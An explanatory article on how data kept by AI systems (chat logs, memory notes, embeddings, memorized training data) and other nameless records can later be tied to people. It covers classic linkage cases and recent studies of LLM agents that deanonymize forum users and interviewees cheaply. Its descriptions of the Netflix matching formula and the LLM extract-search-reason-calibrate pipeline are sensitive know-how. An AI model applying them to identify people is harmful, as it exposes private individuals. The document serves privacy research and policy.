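# How data kept by AI systems can become identifying later: embeddings, chat logs and memorized training data

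## What AI systems keep, and what makes it identifying

Data is retroactively identifiable if nobody could tie it to a person when it was stored but somebody can later. The problem is older than today's AI. In 2006 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had released without names and matched them to public profiles on the film site IMDb. A handful of film preferences was enough to make a match, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Matching records about the same person in two data sets is called linkage, and the outside information about known people, here the IMDb profiles, is called linking data. Successful linkage leads to re-identification, which means that a record without a name now has a person attached to it.

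AI systems keep traces of people in forms that do not look like records about anyone, such as long lists of numbers. AI tools have also made the matching much cheaper. An invented example shows what the traces look like. A bus driver types this into a chatbot:

"I drive a bus in Harnwick and have stiff-person syndrome. Can I keep working?"

The illness is a real, rare disorder of the nervous system that stiffens the muscles. In this example, the fictional town has about forty bus drivers, and few people know of the diagnosis. The 77-character message contains no name, address or date of birth.

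### Four traces of one message

The simplest record is the chat log, which contains messages as the service saved them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that a regular chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and that OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI must keep longer for security or legal reasons, and chats it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the account. While a chat is in the account, OpenAI can see which account it belongs to. Once OpenAI has a disassociated copy, deleting the chat no longer guarantees that the copy is deleted too. That copy still contains any illness, job or town the user mentioned, unless de-identification also removed those details from the text.

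The service may also use a model called an encoder to turn the message into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers computed so that similar inputs get similar lists. OpenAI's smaller text encoder returns 1,536 numbers by default, according to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, whether the input is the driver's one line or ten pages of prose. A person looking at the list sees only small decimals such as −0.0069 and can't tell that the message was about buses.

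The encoder is a function φ that takes a text x and returns its embedding e = φ(x). To compare two texts, a program compares their embeddings a and b, usually by cosine similarity. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₅₃₆b₁₅₃₆. The higher the sum, the more closely related the texts.

This is useful for search. If the driver comes back in a month and asks what the chatbot told her about her muscles, her question will share hardly a word with her original message, but a good encoder will give the two similar lists. A vector database, which stores embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a query, will then bring up the old message. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) lists MemoryBank and A-MEM among the memory systems that store conversations, or facts drawn from them, as embeddings, while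 another system, Zep, builds a graph of people, things and relations. Developers commonly assume that embeddings hide the text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) point out in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that if they don't, an organisation that deletes the text and keeps only the embeddings, perhaps to comply with a data-minimisation policy, may still be keeping the text.

Many chatbots also save notes about a user and carry them into later conversations. ChatGPT stores these notes apart from the chats, and deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude also keeps its notes after the user deletes a chat. The contents of the driver's note would depend on the service and its settings. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the user's role and the people and places in the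 user's life among the things Claude remembers, but Claude leaves out health, religion and politics unless the user opts in. By default, then, the note might read "bus driver, Harnwick" and omit the illness. Omitting the illness limits the harm if the note leaks alone, but it does less to prevent matching, because the job and the town shrink the candidate pool, the set of people to whom a record could still belong, from everyone to forty.

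Finally, the message may end up in a model's training data. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, until the model reproduces patterns in the training text. In a simple statistical model, the weights are a few averages over everybody. Large models have billions of weights, so they can retain details of single records. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) therefore places a trained model anywhere between an aggregate statistic and a copy of the original data. Memorization is the retention in a model's weights of information specific to particular training examples, and extraction is getting the model to output that information. The model might retain only a general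 pattern about illness and work from the driver's line, or it might retain the line nearly word for word. A failed attempt to extract the line does not prove that the model hasn't memorized it, since the attempt may have been too weak.

The phrase "model memory" can refer to training data memorized in the weights or to the notes that a service saves about a user. Data in either kind of memory can become identifying later. The driver can open, correct and delete her notes, but she has no such list of what is memorized in the weights. The public has tended to worry about memorized training data. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that the risks extend well beyond it to retrieval, tools and memory features, partly because users cannot remember everything they have typed in.

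### Recovering the words and tying them to a person

Discussions of leaky embeddings and models often conflate recovery, which means turning the trace back into readable content, with tying, which means connecting that content to a particular person. Someone can succeed at either and fail at the other.

The log entry already contains the words, so the only step left is to tie them to a person. Lermen and colleagues also call deanonymization "a two-step process", but their steps are profiling an anonymous person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity. Both are part of tying text to a person, since their attacker starts with text that anyone can read.

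Someone who holds only the driver's embedding usually has to recover the message first. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) defines this process, called embedding inversion, as finding a second model that takes an embedding and generates text approximately equal to the original. Elaasar and Lopes trained such a model and tested it on 800 health-related prompts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of the driver's message. From the vectors of OpenAI's smaller encoder, it recovered 47.4% of the prompts exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. It would probably be less likely to recover the driver's message exactly. Many test prompts used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have helped the attack, and the study did not measure how often it recovered particular names or places. It could easily get "Harnwick" wrong. Even a perfect reconstruction would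 yield only one sentence about an unnamed driver, which would still have to be tied to a person.

Text memorized in a model's weights can identify a person only after someone extracts it and, unless it includes a name, works out whose it is. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record estimates whether the model was trained on it. This attack recovers no text, but learning that a record was in the training data can be revealing if, say, the data came from the patients of one clinic.

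An attacker can use a stored embedding to identify someone without recovering the original content. Because similar inputs get similar embeddings, the attacker can encode material about known people with the same encoder and see whose embedding is closest to the stored one. For text, this works poorly on its own. Lermen and colleagues tried to link accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, and tuned the attack so that 99% of the matches it claimed were correct. At that setting, searching by embeddings alone found 4.4% of the true matches. When a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) also read the top candidates' profiles and reasoned about them, the attack found 45.1%. The embeddings narrowed the list of candidates, but most of the identification depended on readable text.

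Signals from the body are different because software can match them by pattern alone, without readable content. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, reviewed studies in which software recognised a person's recordings among other people's. Reported accuracy was 95 to 99% for retinal images, 75 to 100% for heart tracings, and as high as 86% for continuous glucose readings. Hallaj and colleagues call this "pseudo-reidentification". The pattern is unique to one person but doesn't reveal who that person is until it is linked to a name.

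### Three changes that make an old trace identifying

A trace can sit untouched on a disk for years and become identifying because something around it has changed. New linking data may have appeared, the tools may have improved, or the trace may have passed to a different holder. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recognise all of these. They state that the likelihood of re-identification typically grows as techniques advance and more additional information becomes available, and that the same information can be anonymous for one holder and not for another. (In EU law the test is whether identification is realistically likely, so a purely theoretical possibility does not count.)

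A log can become identifying when new data appears that can be linked to it. On the day the driver sends her message, an outsider who reads it is left with forty candidates. Two years later, the local newspaper reports on a fundraising walk for a Harnwick driver with stiff-person syndrome and prints her name. That leaves one candidate, though the log hasn't changed. *AgentDoxx* (2026), citing the legal scholar Paul Ohm, calls anonymization guarantees "temporally unstable" for this reason. Medical archives may face the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers have put collections of nameless heart tracings online because they considered linking them to anyone unlikely, but consumer devices now record heart signals too. A company with named recordings of the same people could link the tracings to names. This is still a possibility rather than a documented event, since none of the heart-tracing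 studies in the review by Hallaj and colleagues had names to link to.

Better tools appear to have already made some published transcripts identifying. Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of interviews that an AI had conducted with 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues made profiles from the 33 transcripts in which scientists talked about past research, and gave them to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 11 of the scientists. The researchers judged 9 of the names correct and found that the transcript contradicted the other two. The 9 is an estimate because they had no answer key and checked by hand. Lermen and colleagues say that LLMs mostly use signals that a skilled person would also recognise, but at a much lower cost. Their agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. Redaction that was adequate against a human reader with a few hours to search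 may not be adequate against such an agent.

A chat log can become identifying just by changing hands, without a newspaper report or a capable agent. An outsider can only narrow the message to forty possible drivers, but the bus company might identify the right one in a minute from its sickness records. If the company receives the log, it becomes identifying with its text unchanged.

Bankruptcy is one way data moves like this. In August 2026 PPC Land (2026) reported that Google had won the auction for what court filings in the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines call "Deidentified Data", with a court hearing on the transfer still to come. Winning the auction does not show that Google could match those records to people, or that the terms would let it try. But the airline's customers now have to consider what Google knows as well as what the airline knew. Chat histories can be transferred too. In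 *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the bankrupt chatbot company named a buyer for its platform and said that user information and chat histories would go with it, except those of users under 18. A court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026. The company says that it is not selling to a data buyer and that the chats are moving so that users can keep using them. Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia had opposed the sale of user data. The chats would move with their accounts, so the buyer would not need to re-identify anyone, but the case shows that chats a user chose to share with one company may end up with another.

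Model weights are the hardest trace to keep with one holder. Anyone who receives the file can copy it and examine it without limit, as Brännvall and colleagues note, and the provider cannot take it back. If the weights contain the driver's sentence, people with copies could try to extract it and link it to a person in ten years, using whatever methods and data they have by then.

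## How nameless records are matched to people

In the bus driver's case, a single newspaper report narrowed forty candidates to one. But most matches combine several unremarkable facts, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many are needed.

### Counting who is left

A fact that fits half of the people in a candidate pool gives one bit of information, because it cuts the pool in half. A fact that fits 1 person in 4 gives two bits, and in general a fact that fits 1 in k people gives log₂ k bits. Halving 8 billion 33 times leaves about one person, so it takes about 33 bits to single out one person from all of humanity. A birthday without the year already gives 8.5 of those bits.

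Suppose an attacker holds a nameless record that must belong to one of a city's 1,000,000 residents. The record mentions a job that 1 resident in 500 has, a district where 1 in 40 lives, and a visit to a trade fair. At first only the organisers know who went to the fair, so the attacker can use only the job and the district. Years later the organisers publish the attendance list, which includes 1 resident in 100.

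| Fact | Fits | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | everyone | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Job | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | 2,000 |
| District | 1 in 40 | 5.3 | 50 |
| On the attendance list | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | the right person and about 0.5 others |

The 0.5 is an average. Besides the right person, 49 people have the job and live in the district, and each of them has a 1 in 100 chance of being on the list. The chance that none of them is on it is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%. In that case only the right person fits, and the attacker can name them. Otherwise the attacker has to guess between two or more people. Including correct guesses, the attacker names the right person about 79% of the time. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, call this average success rate "correctness".

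The table multiplies the shares together, which is correct only if the facts are independent, so that knowing someone's job doesn't help the attacker guess their district or whether they went to the fair. Real facts are often related. If the job is dock work and the district is next to the harbour, half of the 2,000 dockers might live there, which leaves 1,000 people instead of 50. About ten of the others will be on the list, and the chance of a unique match is practically zero. Or the fair might have been for that one trade, in which case most of the 50 may have gone and the list hardly narrows the search.

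Related facts can also make a person stand out more than multiplying the shares of the single facts suggests. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the example of a postal district in Hampshire, Illinois, where the census had counted only two black women, though neither the race nor the sex is rare in the United States. Sweeney concluded that combinations have to be counted in the actual population, because the shares of the single facts don't predict them.

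Matching is also less accurate in larger pools, so a small trial can make a method look much better than it would be in practice. By the formula of Rocher and colleagues, a technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% of the time among 1,000 would be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. The formula uses the average number of bits and a measure of how unevenly people fall into groups that share the same facts. Rocher and colleagues tested it on 476 sets of results from different matching methods, and its forecasts for pools ten times larger were typically off by about five percentage points. Rules of thumb based on bits alone did much worse, so bits are a poor way to predict how often a particular attack will succeed, though they help explain why a few facts can be enough to identify someone.

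### Hospital records and a twenty-dollar voter list

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, learned that Massachusetts was about to share its state employees' medical records widely. The state had removed names and addresses but left in date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP (postal) code. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney recalls calculating in her head that 365 days, 2 sexes and 78 years of life make 56,940 combinations, while the average ZIP code has only about 25,000 people. If those people were spread randomly across the combinations, about 64% of them would be alone in theirs.

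Latanya Sweeney tested whether medical records without names could be matched to people by looking for the record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. For $20 she bought the voter list for Cambridge, where he lived, which gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. Weld was the only voter on the list with his ZIP code, birth date and sex, and only one medical record matched all three. Sweeney later estimated from the 1990 census that these three facts were likely to single out 87% of Americans. The figure was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county.

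The 87% figure is probably too high, though it is still widely quoted. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the count and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Sweeney's paper gave too little detail about her method for him to explain the gap, but he suspected it came from the 1990 census tables, which give ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands. The census doesn't publish birthdays, so Golle assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in a ZIP code, the share of them with a birthday to themselves is then (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. The share falls as n grows, so students are hard to single out in college towns, where thousands of people share a sex, a ZIP code and a birth year. Golle also found that when a publisher gives only the year of birth instead of the full date, the share of unique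 people falls from 63% to 0.2%.

Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, challenged the Weld case. The voter list covered only 55% of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents, so another man with Weld's birthday and ZIP code could have been missing from it. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. Using that number in Golle's formula, Barth-Jones calculated a 62% chance that no other man in this group shared Weld's birthday, or 66% if the group had only 150 men.

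That figure looks too low. Sweeney had ruled out the other registered men by checking the voter list, and Barth-Jones himself estimates that about 35% of voting-age residents weren't on it, which would be about 60 of the 174 men. The chance that none of those 60 shared Weld's birthday is about 85%. An attacker would still be wrong too often to be confident in a match.

Barth-Jones's other objection, that Sweeney didn't need the voter list, is better. Weld had collapsed in public at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers had reported the hospital, the dates and the diagnosis. As governor, he was bound to be in a file of state employees' hospital claims, and only one record there had his birth date, sex and ZIP code. So the match was right, but it was the news coverage that confirmed it. Barth-Jones concluded that Weld was a special case, since an attacker would rarely know so much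 about an ordinary patient.

Sweeney's later experiment in Washington State suggests that people who are not public figures can be matched too. For $50 she bought a file of all 648,384 hospital stays in the state in 2011. It had no names but included the ZIP code, age in months, hospital and diagnosis. She then searched a newspaper archive for people whom local papers had reported as hospitalized, mostly after road accidents. Of 81 news stories, 35 matched exactly one hospital record, and an independent party confirmed that all 35 matches were correct. Most of these people were not public figures. As with Weld, an attacker who reads a news story about someone's motorcycle crash can be certain that the person is in the file and know roughly where to look.

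Massachusetts and Washington had released more detail than the usual American standard now permits. Under the "Safe Harbor" rule of HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, hospitals and insurers can share records as de-identified if they remove 18 kinds of detail, including the month and day of every date and usually the last two digits of the ZIP code. The rule doesn't bind states, and Sweeney reports that only three of the 33 states that shared or sold hospital data followed it.

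Attacks on data that does follow the standard have succeeded much less often. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks in which somebody had actually re-identified people. On average, the attackers re-identified about a quarter of the records, but most of the studies were small, and only two used data that had been de-identified to a recognised standard. Only one of those two concerned health data, and its success rate was 0.013%. It appears to be a test that Barth-Jones describes, in which a team working for the US government used commercial data on named people and correctly matched two of about 15,000 patients.

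El Emam and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say whether de-identification works. Sweeney objects to the 0.013% figure because the testers only repeated her Weld attack, on data that by law no longer contained the facts she had used. Her objection is fair, and the testers left out methods like her newspaper one, although she tried that on data with far more detail than HIPAA allows.

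The published record is also skewed in both directions. El Emam and colleagues expected failed attacks to go unpublished because nobody finds them interesting. Sweeney says that more than 20 academic publications rejected her Weld work and that a court sealed the method she had used to re-identify children in a cancer registry. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed in *Correction* that El Emam founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four authors consult on de-identification.

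### Search logs and film ratings

Hospital files have a few fixed columns, so a publisher can decide which ones to blur, but a log of behaviour is harder to protect because somebody might recognise any entry. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published some 20 million searches by over half a million users for researchers to study. It replaced each user's name with a number, which kept all of one person's searches together. Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of *The New York Times* read the searches of user 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the same surname. They found a 62-year-old woman there who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it.

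On October 2, 2006, Netflix released 100,480,507 dated film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a $1 million contest to improve its recommendations. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the file, because it covered only a sample of subscribers and Netflix had altered some of the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger who knew a handful of a subscriber's ratings could usually find that subscriber's record.

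Their attacker knows roughly what one person watched, say eight films with approximate dates and star ratings, and has a program compare this with every record in the file. For each of the eight films that a record also contains, the program adds the following amount to that record's score:

(1 / log n) × (e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30))

Here n is the number of subscribers who rated the film, r is the difference in stars between the attacker's information and the record, and d is the difference in days. If the rating and date match exactly, the second bracket is 1 + 1 = 2. If the rating is one star off and the date is two weeks off, the bracket is still 0.51 + 0.63 = 1.14. The attacker can therefore be wrong about several things and still give the right record a high score.

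The factor 1/log n, where n is the number of subscribers who rated a film, gives extra weight to rare films. An obscure documentary narrows the search far more than a hit that thousands of people have rated. A film that 100 subscribers rated counts 2.5 times as much as one that 100,000 rated.

Some record always has the highest score, even if the person isn't in the file, and only about one subscriber in eight was. To guard against false matches, the program divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, and reports no match if the result is below 1.5. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting a person's record and running the search again. The program nearly always correctly reported no match.

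The attack singled out 99% of the records using eight film ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Finding one record among 480,189 takes 19 bits of information, and for the other 32% of subscribers the attacker needed only about 3 more bits, equivalent to choosing among eight records. Dates helped a lot, but without them an attacker who knew eight films outside the 500 most rated, and was right about six, could still single out 84% of subscribers.

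The attack works because most subscribers in the file had nobody else whose list of films was even moderately similar to theirs. Narayanan and Shmatikov base a proof on this, given here in simplified form. If a wrong record matches at most half of the films in the right one, and the attacker learns m of the person's films at random, the chance that the wrong record matches all of them is at most (1/2)ᵐ. With N records in the file, the expected number of such false matches is at most N × (1/2)ᵐ. If the file were ten times larger, the attacker would therefore need only three or four more films to keep this limit about the same.

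The proof also doesn't assume that a person's film choices are independent. Its only randomness is in which films the attacker learns about, so it holds even though people who like one horror film tend to like others. It does require those films to be a random sample, which an attacker who has only heard someone talk about the big hits won't have. When Narayanan and Shmatikov measured how many bits of information a single film gives, they warned against adding up the bits for several films, because the audiences overlap.

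Narayanan and Shmatikov tested their method on only a few dozen real IMDb users, because the site's terms restricted automated copying. Two of the users matched Netflix records, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations between the best and second-best candidates. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. The researchers couldn't check the two matches against Netflix's customer list, but a gap of 15 is very unlikely to occur by chance. One of the matched records contained strong opinions on political and religious films that the person hadn't rated in public. The researchers also searched the data for acquaintances who had given them their real rating histories, and found two. Only 1 of 306 ratings differed for one of them and 5 of 229 for the other, so Netflix had hardly altered the data. According to Sweeney, the work led to action by the US Federal Trade Commission and a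 lawsuit that Netflix settled.

These attacks all needed structured data, such as a film, a star rating and a date. The LLM attack by Lermen and colleagues takes the same approach but uses models to extract the facts from ordinary writing.

### Four places and times

A phone network can record which antenna a phone uses and when. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of such records for 1.5 million people, accurate to the hour and to the area around an antenna. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

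To link one of these traces to a name, an attacker also needs four points about a known person, perhaps from old location-tagged posts or from seeing the person in a few places. Such points may become available long after the phone company stored the trace.

Critics objected that 1.5 million people is a small dataset, and that in a file covering a whole country many people would share the same four points. El Emam estimated that only about 1% would still be unique among some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested his method and found that it assumes every person who isn't unique shares their points with exactly one other person, which gives the lowest estimate the data permits. When they applied the method to a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that 30% of a million people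 would be unique given two points, but the true figure was about 70%.

"The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets" estimates that four known places and times would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. That figure is extrapolated from a model built on three months of records from a million people. The proven minimum is 22%, rising to 87% with a fifth point. I would trust the general finding more than the 93%, since changing the model's assumptions about how people move lowered some estimates substantially.

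### Stored DNA and growing family trees

DNA is the clearest example of a record that becomes identifying in storage. The sequence stays the same for decades while people add their own DNA, with their names, to genealogy databases it can be compared against.

In many societies, surnames pass from father to son, as the Y chromosome does. In *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*, Gymrek, McGuire and colleagues (2013) used this to identify men whose genomes researchers had posted online without names. They took the pattern of short repeated stretches on each man's Y chromosome and searched for similar patterns in public databases where amateur genealogists list their results by surname. They projected that this would give the right surname for about 12% of white American men. Many men share a surname, but also knowing the man's age and state of residence typically narrows the list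 to about a dozen. Using family trees and other public records as well, they identified nearly 50 people from Utah families who had taken part in research.

By 2018, an attacker could trace nameless DNA to a person through relatives, without needing a surname. That April, police in California arrested a man for a series of murders in the 1970s and 1980s after finding his distant relatives by comparing old crime-scene DNA with profiles on a genealogy website that hadn't existed at the time of the crimes. Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity Inference of Genomic Data Using Long-Range Familial Searches*, used the data of 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests to estimate that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would turn up a third cousin or closer relative.

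Erlich and colleagues estimated that a match to a third cousin leaves about 850 candidates. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles removes 57% of them, and knowing the person's age to within five years removes 91% of the rest. Knowing the sex halves what remains, leaving 16 or 17 people, few enough to check one by one.

They also estimated that a database covering just 2% of a population would contain a third cousin or closer relative of nearly everyone in it. In the Weld case, Barth-Jones relied on the fact that residents who had never registered to vote couldn't be found through the voter list. Genetic databases remove that protection, because a person who has never taken a DNA test can be found through a cousin who has. El Emam and colleagues had left genetic data out of their review, partly because the existing ways of de-identifying it offered no strong guarantee.

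### Whether the risk keeps growing

In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), Paul Ohm argued that each re-identification makes the next one easier. Somebody who has linked two data sets knows more about the people in them and can use that knowledge to identify them in a third. A leak that looks harmless, such as a list of films, therefore adds to the risk from every other nameless record about the same people. Ohm thought that useful data could never be perfectly anonymous, and that lawmakers should stop treating the removal of names as a solution.

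Narayanan and Shmatikov describe the same effect for a single person. Once somebody has tied a subscriber's film history to her name, mentioning a few of the films can identify her even if she uses a new account elsewhere under an invented name. Deleting the original file wouldn't help her if the person who made the match kept a copy.

The law professor Jane Yakowitz argued that critics had overstated or misunderstood the famous cases, and Barth-Jones wrote that very few people, if any, were known to have been harmed by a verified re-identification. Sweeney also found no reported privacy violations from the state hospital databases. She doubted that this meant much, because most patients don't know the databases exist and couldn't trace a lost job or a refused loan back to them.

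One weakness in Ohm's argument is that linking data goes stale. People move house, change jobs and marry, and El Emam and colleagues warn that a match between data from different periods may look right but be wrong. So the risk rises most over time for facts that never change, such as a birth date or a DNA sequence, and for dated events that somebody else has also recorded, such as a motorcycle crash in a newspaper archive. For facts that do change, an attacker needs linking data from the same period as the record. Anyone who kept the 1997 voter list, for example, can still match it to a hospital record from 1997.

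## Chat logs and other free text

Forum posts and chats can reveal as much about a person as a row in a hospital file. Their writers were protected mostly by the labor of reading them. A program can compare film ratings or ZIP codes directly, but somebody had to read ordinary prose, pick out the remarks that described the writer, and look for a person who fitted them. Two reporters did this for one user in AOL's search file, and naming the others would have meant starting again for each one. Investigators went to that trouble only for a few valuable targets. Lermen and colleagues call the protection everyone else had "practical obscurity".

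Language models now do the reading and much of the searching needed to identify people from free text. Lermen and colleagues built a web-searching agent that costs $1 to $4 per person, and all their experiments with it cost less than $2,000 in total. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, spent less than $0.50 and about four minutes on each interview transcript. At those prices, someone can try to identify thousands of people without a particular reason to be interested in any of them.

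### From posts to a match

Lermen and colleagues match many people at once with a four-stage method: extract, search, reason and calibrate. For example, an attacker might have a list of named LinkedIn profiles and want to find each person's account among 89,000 anonymous ones on the forum Hacker News.

In the extract stage, an LLM reads an account's posts and writes a short profile with details such as city, line of work, programming languages and hobbies. Narayanan and Shmatikov could skip this step because Netflix's ratings already came in columns.

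In the search stage, an encoder turns every profile into an embedding, and a program finds the accounts whose embeddings are closest to the LinkedIn profile's. This is fast enough to run over the whole forum, but the right account often isn't the closest match. In one test, it was among the closest 15 about 80% of the time.

In the reason stage, an LLM reads the shortlist of 100 accounts and picks the most likely match, or none. A stronger model then checks that pick more carefully. Two profiles may have similar embeddings because both mention Denver and the same programming language, even though one writer grew up in Denver and the other moved there at forty. A model that reads the text can detect the difference.

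In the calibrate stage, the attacker decides which picks to believe. The checking model gives each pick a confidence score, and the attacker claims only the picks that score above some threshold. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, the share of claimed matches that are right, but lowers recall, the share of all true matches that the attack finds. A scammer who writes to thousands of people can tolerate more mistakes than a police force can, so the scammer would set a lower threshold.

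### Tests on forum accounts

Researchers can test a deanonymization attack only on people whose identity they already know, which rules out truly anonymous users. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with Hacker News users who link to their own LinkedIn page. They had an LLM remove names, links, handles and anything else that a simple web search would trace to the owner. The text still mentioned universities, local businesses, ages and interests. Then they checked whether the attack could match the accounts to the right LinkedIn pages.

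The agent received 338 of these profiles and searched the open web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and almost always gave no name for the rest, for 90% precision and 67% recall. It did less well on Reddit. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics and gave wrong names for 5. It correctly named 9 of 36 people who had asked for comments on their résumés and gave a wrong name for 1. It probably found so few people in this second group because their posts were mostly general talk about software jobs.

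The four-stage method searches a fixed pool instead of the open web, so Lermen and colleagues could test it on more people and compare it with a version of the Netflix attack. The recall figures below are at 99% precision.

| Test | People to match | Candidate pool | Four-stage method | Netflix-style method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
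| Film posts in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third | about 0% |

For the film test, the researchers separated each person's posts in Reddit's main film community from their posts in five smaller ones, and reduced both sets to film titles, estimated ratings and dates. On average the two sets had only 2.5 films in common, and for about half the people they had only one. This small overlap explains most of the poor result, since recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people with one shared film and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

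The test with a one-year gap most closely resembles abandoning one account and opening another. The attack had to rely on lasting details, such as a profession, a city or a long-standing hobby, and it still matched a third of the people with almost no mistakes. But these were prolific commenters, each active for at least three years with at least 100 comments on each side of the gap.

The 45.1% figure is uncertain. At 99% precision it amounts to about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones, so one or two more mistakes among the most confident matches could move the threshold a long way. Elsewhere in the paper, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same pool and precision, which is still far above 0.1%.

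Matching gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, but only gradually. At 90% precision, recall on the LinkedIn test fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results for all pool sizes, starting from 10 candidates, and it falls about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase. Extending that line gives a recall of 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, though nobody has run the attack on pools that large. Recall for search by embeddings alone fell faster, from 47.6% to 26.6%, and would reach zero by 10 million candidates if a line fitted the same way were extended.

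In all these tests the right person was somewhere in the pool. A real attacker often can't count on that, and every person who isn't there is another chance for a false match. Let π be the share of the attacker's targets who are in the pool, R the share of those whom the attack matches correctly, W the share whom it matches to someone else, and F the share of absent targets to whom it still assigns a match. Then

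precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an attacker matches 40% of the targets who are in the pool to the right person and 2% to the wrong person, and also finds a false match for 1% of the targets who aren't in the pool. If every target is in the pool, 95% of the matches are right. If only 1 in 100 is, then 10,000 targets yield 40 right matches, 2 wrong ones and 99 false matches for people who aren't in the pool, so only 28% of the matches are right. To raise that share, the attacker has to set a higher threshold and accept fewer matches.

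Lermen and colleagues estimate that their attack would still find about 9% of the findable people at 90% precision if only 1 target in 10,000 were in the pool. The evidence for this estimate is weak. They tested 5,000 targets who were not in the pool, and by the formula a single false match among them would have put precision at about 4%, so the estimate depends on there being none. But zero false matches in 5,000 tests is compatible with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, at which about 98% of the claimed matches would be wrong.

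Lermen and colleagues also point out a selection bias. People who publicly link their accounts may never have cared about anonymity, and they probably reveal more than people who do care. The halves of a split account are also more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart. The measured recall is therefore probably too high for people trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for these people, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average profile.

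Even if that is right, precision would fall. Suppose the agent had tried to identify 338 people who were more careful, and had identified 30 of them correctly instead of 226, while still naming 25 wrong ones. Its precision would have been 55%. An attacker could get back to 90% only by giving up some of the 30 correct identifications.

Some of the Hacker News and Reddit posts may also have been in the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues can't rule this out, but they found that giving a model more time to reason improved the results, which memorization alone wouldn't explain.

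### Scientists and their papers

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interview transcripts, including 125 with scientists. The data was real, and the people interviewed hadn't linked themselves to it. The AI interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, but it is hard to describe a project without mentioning its subject and methods. Scientists who finish a project usually publish a paper with the same details under their own names.

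Li found 24 transcripts that mentioned a published work and had a model search the web for matching publications. The model rated its confidence as very high for seven. Li compared those transcripts with the publications and accepted six of the matches. Some of the matches were theses, which have one author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to a small group, unless the scientist also mentioned their part in the project.

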